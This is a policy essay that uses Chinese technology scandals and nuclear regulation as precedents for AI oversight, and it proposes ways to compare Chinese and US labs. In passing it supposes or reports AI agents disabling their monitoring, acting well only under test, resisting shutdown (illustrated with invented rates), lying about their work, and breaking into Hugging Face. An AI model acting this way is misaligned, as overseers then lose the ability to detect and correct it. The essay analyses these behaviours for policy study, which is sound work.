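No misaligned AI system has yet caused a public disaster in China, so the nearest guide to how the party-state would respond to one is its record with other technologies it promoted that later went wrong. A common account describes a cycle in which officials let a new industry grow with few rules until an accident or fraud shocks the public, respond with a fast campaign of inspections and punishments, and introduce lasting rules later.

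### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had altered a gene in the embryos to protect the children from HIV. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025), the organisers of an international summit, including Chinese experts, had said three years earlier that nobody should attempt this until scientists had resolved the safety problems. The ethics committee that should have stopped the experiment did not follow the regulations.

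Reporters exposed He Jiankui's experiment. He hoped to publish in Nature, which requires researchers to register clinical trials, so on 8 November he belatedly posted the details in a Chinese registry. MIT Technology Review found the entry and published the story on 25 November.

The authorities began investigating He Jiankui at once. Thirteen months later a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

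The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, because China's criminal law did not yet specifically cover implanting edited embryos. An amendment in March 2021 filled that gap, and *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* lists three other laws from 2021 and 2022 that added ethical rules for such research. A prosecutor trying to punish a laboratory for letting an AI agent improve itself unsupervised would have a similar problem today, since no Chinese rule clearly forbids it.

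### A death in Shanghai

No gene-edited babies are publicly known to have been born in China since then. But a related failure occurred in the use of gene editing to treat living patients, which the new criminal law did not cover. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl with a rare genetic disorder that was not life-threatening died in Shanghai, a week after doctors injected her with an experimental gene-editing therapy.

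A Shanghai government task force later found that the researchers had not promptly given the head of the clinical trial the results of a safety study in monkeys, according to CCTV News's *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026). Live Science's *6-year-old in China dies after experimental treatment, investigation finds* reports that four of the monkeys had developed moderate to severe liver damage. The task force also found that the hospital's ethics committee had asked for more safety data, then approved the trial without receiving it.

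Local officials knew about the death long before the public did. Live Science reports that the hospital paid a fine of about $3,600 and that the university took no action after the parents complained. The researchers published their animal experiments in Nature in February 2026 without mentioning that a patient had died. The public learned of the death only in July, nearly 16 months after it happened, when Science and Retraction Watch published a joint investigation, *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026).

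After that the authorities moved quickly. The university was investigating within three days, according to CNA's *Chinese university investigating girl's death in gene-editing trial* (2026). In November the task force announced penalties for eight people. Two researchers lost their jobs, and the hospital's former deputy head received a party warning. The task force also said that members of the research team had accepted about 1.06 million yuan in money and gifts from the family.

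The gene-editing trial in which a girl died had needed only local review. The National Health Commission circulated draft rules on new biomedical technologies in 2019 in response to the He Jiankui case, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule*. A regulation took effect only in May 2026. It limits such trials to top-tier hospitals, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026), which also mentions two other deaths in gene-therapy trials that came to light after the girl's.

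The Shanghai case is probably the most useful precedent for AI, though the least famous. A safety test had produced a warning, but the person in charge of giving the treatment to a patient did not get the warning in time. Similarly, one team at an AI company could find that an agent disabled its monitoring, and another team could release the agent without seeing the result.

### The Wenzhou train crash

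On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. According to Railway Gazette's account of the official report, a fuse failed in a signalling unit during a storm. The unit then showed a false green signal and apparently stopped detecting trains on one stretch of track. A technician noticed three faulty signals but missed the false green one.

A train then stopped on that stretch for more than seven minutes. The control room's display showed the track as clear, so the dispatcher let the next train proceed. When the first train moved on and reappeared on the display, staff had less than a minute to warn the second driver.

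The signal turned green when it broke, instead of red as a safe signal would, so the instrument used to supervise the trains showed no problem. An AI model that behaves well only during tests would mislead its supervisors in much the same way.

There had been warnings about the railways, though not about this unit. According to China Brief (2011), a German expert had wanted the drivers on an earlier line to train for two to three months, but their managers cut the training to 10 days. People's Daily had reported this seven months before the crash. The railway minister, Liu Zhijun, had lost his job over corruption in February 2011, and his successor had cut top speeds, largely out of concern that corruption had made the new lines unsafe.

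The official report harshly criticised the people who built and approved the signalling. According to Han (2012), the design institute had no formal team to develop the signalling unit and had not fully assessed it. The railway ministry then let workers install it before it had been tested enough.

The ministry dismissed three officials the day after the crash, and the government suspended approvals for new lines in August. China Brief reports that social media users had meanwhile spread the news that crews had hastily buried wreckage and reopened the line before the investigation was complete. The investigators missed their legal deadline of 20 November and published their report in late December. It held 54 officials responsible but did not mention criminal penalties, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011). Shine's *54 officials punished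 for deadly bullet train crash* notes that the report also criticised the ministry for releasing information too slowly.

After the Wenzhou train crash, the government slowed trains down and ordered more safety checks but kept its plans for the network, as Yang and Cao (2012) correctly predicted in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China’s High-Speed Railway Plan*. In 2013 it abolished the railway ministry, which had both run the trains and regulated them, and gave those jobs to separate bodies. The crash was only one reason for this change, along with debt and corruption.

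The network has since grown several times larger without another crash on that scale. Wenzhou is therefore the best evidence among these cases that the party-state can make a prestigious technology safer without abandoning it.

### The collapse of peer-to-peer lending

Peer-to-peer lending platforms are websites that match people who want to lend money with people who want to borrow it. Chinese leaders encouraged internet finance in the early 2010s. Tang writes in *China’s P2P purge leaves millions of victims out in the cold* that the platforms were once touted as a model for reshaping the country's finances.

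Huang (2022), in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China*, blames the platforms' guarantees that lenders would get their principal back. A peer-to-peer platform is supposed only to introduce lenders to borrowers, so the lender bears the loss if a borrower defaults. After 2012, growing competition for lenders forced platforms to offer guarantees, and by 2016 almost all of them did. This effectively made them banks, usually without a bank's reserves, and a few defaults could start a run.

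This is close to the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. The guarantee brought in customers immediately, while the danger came later and fell mostly on other people. Huang adds that having more platforms made them harder for regulators to monitor.

One platform, Ezubao, collapsed in December 2015 with 38 billion yuan in unpaid loans from 895,000 lenders. A Beijing court later sentenced its founder to life in prison. Huang lists 6,292 platform closures. The owners ran away in 19% of them, and regulators investigated another 6% for possible fraud.

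Regulators began to clean up the peer-to-peer lending industry in 2016, but lending didn't peak until 2017, at 2.8 trillion yuan. In late 2019 officials told the remaining platforms to become small loan companies within two years, according to South China Morning Post's *P2P*. Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020) reported that none of about 5,000 platforms was left by mid-November 2020.

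Closing the industry did not repay its customers, who were still owed more than 800 billion yuan in August 2020. By the following February the police had recovered just over 80 billion yuan, about a tenth of the amount owed, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

Eight large AI developers should be much easier to supervise than thousands of small peer-to-peer lenders. But Beijing could do without those lenders, because banks could make the same loans. It is unlikely to close the AI industry, because its economic plans depend on it, so a threat to do so would not frighten AI developers much.

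### The Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three students. According to Xiaomi, the car's driver-assistance system was in control at 116 km/h when it detected an obstacle at roadworks. The system warned the driver and began to brake. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning.

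In 2021 a Chinese entrepreneur had already died in a Nio car while using a similar system, but carmakers went on advertising "smart driving". On 28 February 2025, a month before the Xiaomi crash, the industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and to report software updates.

The crash made officials enforce those instructions. On 16 April the ministry summoned the carmakers and told them to stop using customers to test unfinished features. In September it published a draft mandatory safety standard, which it planned to apply to new models from 2027. The same month Xiaomi recalled almost 117,000 cars because the system might not recognise or handle extreme situations. No Xiaomi executive is publicly known to have been punished.

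Xiaomi could carry out the recall by sending the cars new software, but an AI developer can't update copies of its model that people have already downloaded. The crash also shows a weakness in China's 2026 guidelines on AI agents. They give the user the final say over an agent's decisions, but the user may have only a few seconds to use it, as the driver of the SU7 did.

### How well the cycle fits

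In all four cases officials responded quickly once the failure was public, and in three of them the main reform took around two years.

| Case | First response | Main reform | Time from exposure to reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies | Investigation at once | Criminal ban, March 2021 | 27 months |
| Wenzhou crash | Dismissals the next day | Separate railway regulator, March 2013 | 20 months |
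| Peer-to-peer lending | Clean-up within months | Lending rules, August 2016; closure, November 2020 | 8 months; 59 months |
| Xiaomi crash | Meeting with carmakers after 18 days | Mandatory standard, planned for January 2027 | 21 months |

Two years is a reasonable time to spend writing a railway law, but it is a long time in AI. DeepSeek released two versions of V4 Pro within four months in 2026, so a rule that took 20 months to write might describe models that companies had already replaced several times.

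The cases fit the beginning of the cycle less well. He Jiankui broke existing regulations, and the instructions to carmakers came before the Xiaomi crash. The main problem was a lack of enforcement. The CAC drafted its rules on generative AI services in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and without waiting for a disaster. Beijing can evidently act early when it sees a threat to its control of information, but it is much less certain that it would do so for a model that deceives its developer.

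Campaign-style enforcement, in which officials concentrate inspections and punishments into a short period, also has the weakness that companies can wait for it to end. In *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms*, He and Li (2020) found that the owners of failing platforms were much less likely to run off with investors' money just before major political events. The most likely reason is that they expected the authorities to be especially alert then, though local officials may also have helped keep weak platforms going until the event was over.

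In April 2025 the CAC used this method on AI, beginning a three-month campaign against misuse that included unregistered services and fake videos. A campaign suits such problems because inspectors can find a fake video and delete it. But finding out whether a company's AI agents deceive people requires testing every important new model, including those released after the campaign ends.

Quick punishment can also give officials a reason to hide the next failure. China Brief criticised the dismissal of three people after Wenzhou as a symptom of poor accountability rather than a cure, because the problems went well beyond them. The final report on the accident did better by explaining in detail how the signalling unit had come into service, which engineers elsewhere would need to know to avoid the same mistake.

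### Nuclear power, the case without a scandal

In 2011 China Brief warned that nuclear power might repeat the mistakes of the railways. The government's 2007 plan was for 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020, but officials and industry groups had begun to suggest 70, 86 or more than 100. China was also importing several foreign reactor designs at once and needed to train staff for all of them.

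The feared disaster has not happened, and many experts consider China's civil nuclear regulation a success. Within a week of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Beijing halted approvals for new plants. It resumed them the following year under stricter standards, and by the end of 2020 the country had about 50 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, much closer to the original plan than to the higher suggestions. The leadership slowed a favoured industry because of an accident in another country. It has not responded as strongly in AI since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

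Several things made nuclear plants easier to oversee than AI developers. A handful of state-owned companies run them all, and an inspector can visit every reactor. China set up its nuclear safety regulator in 1984, seven years before its first nuclear plant produced electricity, so the regulator did not have to catch up with an existing industry. China has also invited foreign experts to review the safety of its plants. These reviews are separate from the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular inspections, which mainly check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

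State ownership can't be the main explanation, because the state owned the railways too. The railway ministry built the lines and judged whether they were safe, while the nuclear regulator does not own or run reactors. That difference is a better guide for AI policy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most likely inspector of advanced models, also builds them.

China's record of no severe nuclear accidents is weak evidence of good oversight, because such accidents are rare everywhere. The world's reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years or so and had three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one every 6,700 years of operation. China's reactors have run for roughly 700 years in total. At the world's average rate, they would have had about a 90% chance of avoiding a severe accident so far. The regulator's actions, such as tightening standards after Fukushima,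 are better evidence.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In each of the four scandals, the victims could be counted and officials could stop the source of the harm. The police could arrest a fraudulent lender, and the railway could take a faulty signal out of service. A model's misalignment, however, may stay hidden for months, and officials may be unable to recall the model once people have downloaded copies.

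Victims also matter because they keep a case from being dropped. The parents in Shanghai complained to the university, wrote to Nature and finally spoke to reporters. If an AI agent has so far deceived only its developer, there is no family to pursue the case in this way.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because people study He Jiankui and Wenzhou for what went wrong. Suppose Chinese regulators oversaw 20 risky technologies and prevented a disaster in 16 of them. A researcher who looked only at the other four would conclude that regulators always act too late. Researchers could also overrate the regulators, since some failures may have stayed secret, as the death in Shanghai nearly did.

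Adding nuclear power helps only a little, because it was chosen for having gone well. A fairer test would begin with technologies chosen before their results were known. In 2010, for example, the State Council named seven strategic industries, including biotechnology, new energy and electric cars. A researcher could list the main products in each, then record when regulators first learned of a serious danger and whether they acted before anyone was hurt.

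## What a comparison with the United States can prove

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more about their models' safety than DeepSeek does. This gap could fairly be blamed on Beijing if the two countries formed a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control expose one group, but not a similar one, to a cause.

In London in 1854, for example, two water companies served houses on the same streets, and one drew its water from a stretch of the Thames polluted with sewage. The physician John Snow found that that company's customers died of cholera at several times the rate of the other's. The comparison worked because the two groups were alike in almost everything except their water. It also helped that one family's choice of company didn't affect the neighbours' water.

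A comparison of China and the United States cannot isolate the effect of party-state oversight, because the countries differ in chips, money, language and much else besides politics, and each country's companies respond to the other's. The Future of Life Institute notes that when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they could support a pause, they mean one that companies in several countries, including China, would begin at the same time. If Chinese competition leads American laboratories to test less, American companies are no longer an example of AI development free of the party-state's influence. The difference in risk between the countries would then understate any harm that Beijing causes.

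Even if a laboratory sent a million prompts to Chinese and American models and measured very precisely how they differ, it would still be comparing just one country that has a party-state with one that doesn't.

The comparison can still disprove sweeping claims. Elon Musk's xAI got an F in the institute's index, so a company can evidently have poor safety practices without party-state oversight.

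### Chips and export controls

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese figure understates what the country's developers can use, because they still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips they access through partners abroad, as Graylin and colleagues report. But the United States still has far more resources, with four American companies alone planning to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings.

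A shortage of chips probably makes Chinese oversight look worse than it is, because a laboratory with little spare computing power will run fewer safety tests. Alvin Graylin's contacts, who said that export controls lead laboratories to cut corners, had an interest in blaming Washington. They had less reason to exaggerate the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese-made chips, which leaves less time for alignment.

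On tests of dangerous abilities, the bias is in the opposite direction. A model trained with less computing power is usually weaker, so it looks safer, and Beijing's oversight might get credit for an effect of American export controls.

The claim that a shortage of good chips leads laboratories to cut corners could be tested inside China. Paul Triolo writes that Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in South-East Asia, while Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's weaker chips. If the claim is right, Moonshot should test its models more thoroughly than Zhipu, after allowing for the companies' difference in size.

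The limited supply of chips also makes it hard to tell why Chinese developers focus so much on cheap, efficient models. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). But if a shortage of computing power is the main reason for the focus on efficiency, Chinese developers would race harder as soon as they got more chips, and state policy would deserve little credit for their present pace.

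### Months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own servers, first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

The gap in hacking skills was larger. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models of the spring. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4's 157 and GPT-5.5's 162. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

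Chinese models lag behind American ones, which makes them look safer on any test of what a model can do. The lag may make Chinese companies look worse on disclosure, because a company has more to explain, and more people ask it to, once its model can break into a bank's computer systems. Its effect on tests of behaviour, such as whether a model accepts shutdown, depends on whether newer models behave better or worse than older ones.

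### Borrowed methods and copied answers

Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories expect to borrow from American alignment work. This borrowing makes their models look better than Chinese oversight alone would have made them. It also makes the companies' own safety research look more limited, since a developer that can read how Anthropic reduced deception has less reason to study the problem itself.

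American companies say that some Chinese developers go much further and train on American models' answers. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its models more than 150 million times, according to Winzheng's *Anthropic Publishes 154-Page Threat Report* (2026). Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits its own designs. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘宗明 [She Zongming], 2026), a commentary on the news site ifeng, calls K3.1 Pro the best counterexample to the copying charge, because Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. That counts against the claim that Chinese progress depends entirely on copying, but Moonshot could still have used answers collected earlier.

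If Chinese developers copy American models, the two countries' models will be more alike. Kimi and Claude might do equally well on a shutdown test because Kimi learned from Claude, so the result wouldn't show that Beijing's oversight had no effect.

### Open weights and outside critics

Researchers can download most leading Chinese models and test them without the developer's filters, but can test the leading American ones only through the companies' own services. This difference makes Chinese models look worse. For example, it would be unfair to compare V4 Pro's shutdown results, measured without guardrails, to those of a guarded American model.

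A researcher could get around this problem by comparing K3.1 Pro with Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model. Raschka estimates that Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, which put it roughly three months behind K3.1 Pro. The researcher could download both and test them in the same way. The Chinese model is the more capable of the two, so the bias from ability would be reversed.

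American companies also have more independent evaluators, journalists and whistleblowers watching them. These critics make the companies look worse by exposing failures and better by pushing them to publish test results. Research culture also affects what laboratories publish. If Americans in the field already think in terms of AGI, as Matt Sheehan says, an American laboratory would probably write about loss of control even if no official asked. A Chinese laboratory's silence on the subject may reflect different expectations about AI more than fear of the state.

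Weak civil society should count as a confound, meaning another difference that could explain the result, when the aim is to learn what filing, state investment and content rules do. Because the party restricts independent groups, weak civil society is part of the effect when judging party-state rule as a whole.

### Two mixed systems

The United States is a poor example of AI development without state control. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds in June 2026, within days of its public release, and later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model.

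The US government otherwise prefers persuasion. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported the same day that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But a company that has seen the government suspend a rival's model will probably take a voluntary accord seriously. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

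Chinese developers fight price wars, and Cheng and Lim found that the state is usually a minority shareholder in private AI firms. Comparing China and the United States therefore measures the difference between two mixtures of state and market. If both governments push their companies to do more testing, the companies may end up similar even though state pressure made a large difference in each country.

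Oversight in the United States is also changing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If China's planned standard on agent safety took effect in early 2027 and Chinese and American models then improved by the same amount, the comparison would not show whether the standard had done nothing or had worked as well as the American auditors.

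### Comparing models of equal ability

A researcher can at least remove most of the capability lag by comparing models with the same score. On 3 December the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Fable 5.1, which had reached 337 on 1 September, is a fairer comparison. The table uses invented figures for how often each model interferes with its own shutdown to show how much the choice of model could matter.

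| Assumption | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 (equal ability) | Fable 5.2 (leader) | Gap with leader | Gap with equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models behave better | 30% | 26% | 10% | 20 points | 4 points |
| More capable models resist more | 30% | 10% | 26% | 4 points | 20 points |

In the first case, most of Kimi's apparent disadvantage comes from comparing it with a more advanced model. In the second, the comparison with the leader hides a large gap unrelated to the lag.

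The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough version of this comparison. They cover more than disclosure but depend heavily on it. Of the 37 indicators in the summer 2026 edition, 35 carried over from winter 2025. Zhipu got a D- in the summer and OpenAI got a C. A half-year lag would not explain that gap, because OpenAI's winter grade was even higher, at C+. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the same grades in both editions, so comparing Zhipu with their winter grades gives the same result as using their summer ones.

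The matching reverses the result for xAI, because Zhipu's D- beats xAI's current F but is below the D that xAI had in winter. A half-year lag can therefore change how Chinese companies rank against a weaker American company, but it can't explain why they do worse than the three American leaders.

Which US model counts as Kimi's equal depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cites a different index, on which Kimi scored 55 while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Yet Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, so the three tied models may not be equally capable. A researcher should compare Kimi with all three.

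Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that uses 17 benchmarks, estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Someone who matches models by their public scores could therefore be comparing a Chinese model with an American one that is several months more advanced.

Matching models by ability has two further drawbacks. The American model is older, so the Chinese developer had more time to learn from other companies' accidents, which biases the comparison in China's favour. Matching also leaves out any effect of oversight on the pace of development. If content rules delayed Moonshot by three months, for example, that delay might have made the world safer. It would be best to publish results both for models of equal ability and for models released at the same time.

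### Comparisons within China

Comparing Chinese companies with one another keeps the language, the national regulator and much of the chip shortage the same. The simplest design compares developers that have state shareholders with those that don't. However, companies that resist state investment often plan to expand abroad, where customers may demand safety tests. State-backed developers could then look worse even if state investment did no harm.

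Eight companies are also a very small sample. Suppose four have state investors and four don't, and four of the eight publish shutdown tests. If ownership made no difference, there would still be a 24% chance that at least three of those four were state-backed. Only a perfect split, with all four state-backed, would be convincing, since the chance of that is 1 in 70. And because the same regulator oversees all eight companies, even a perfect split would show only the effect of ownership, not the effect of regulation.

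It would be better to follow one developer through a change in the rules. Concordia AI's comparison of the April and August versions of V4 Pro comes close, but no single rule that could explain the improvement took effect between them. The agent guidelines of May 2026 may provide a better opportunity, because they are stricter for sensitive sectors than for office software. A researcher could test one company's hospital agent and office agent before and after regulators impose the stricter requirements. If only the hospital agent improved, the requirements would be a plausible cause, unless the company had also changed that agent for another reason.

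A third design compares the service a company has filed in China with the version it offers abroad. A tester could give both the same 1,000 coding tasks and count how often each lies about its work. The China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* similarly compared models' answers in Chinese and English. But if both versions use the same weights, any effect of content training will appear in both, and the comparison will show only the effect of the outer filters.

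| Comparison | Result that suggests oversight lowers risk | Result that suggests it raises risk |
|---|---|---|
| One developer before and after state investment | It tests new models for longer before release | It releases them sooner, with fewer tests |
| Hospital and office agents before and after a rule | The hospital agent becomes easier to shut down | The hospital agent passes the required tests but deceives more in others |
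| Filed and foreign versions | The filed version reports its own mistakes more often | The filed version lies more about its code |
| Chinese and third-country developers | Chinese models behave better than those of similar companies elsewhere | Chinese models behave worse |

The last design requires a country without a party-state whose developers, like China's, are short of chips, behind the frontier and inclined to publish their weights. France comes fairly close. Its leading developer, Mistral, scored 0.33 out of 4.3 in the Future of Life Institute's index, below DeepSeek's 0.47, Alibaba's 0.87 and Zhipu's 0.88.

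Mistral's grade is evidence against blaming the party-state for all of the Chinese companies' poor grades, since it shows that a smaller company trying to catch up can do just as badly in a democracy. But Mistral is only one company, and deadlines for complying with European AI rules were still approaching when the institute collected its evidence. If Mistral's grade rises sharply now that those deadlines are passing and the Chinese grades don't change, China's lack of binding rules on severe risks will look like a more important cause.
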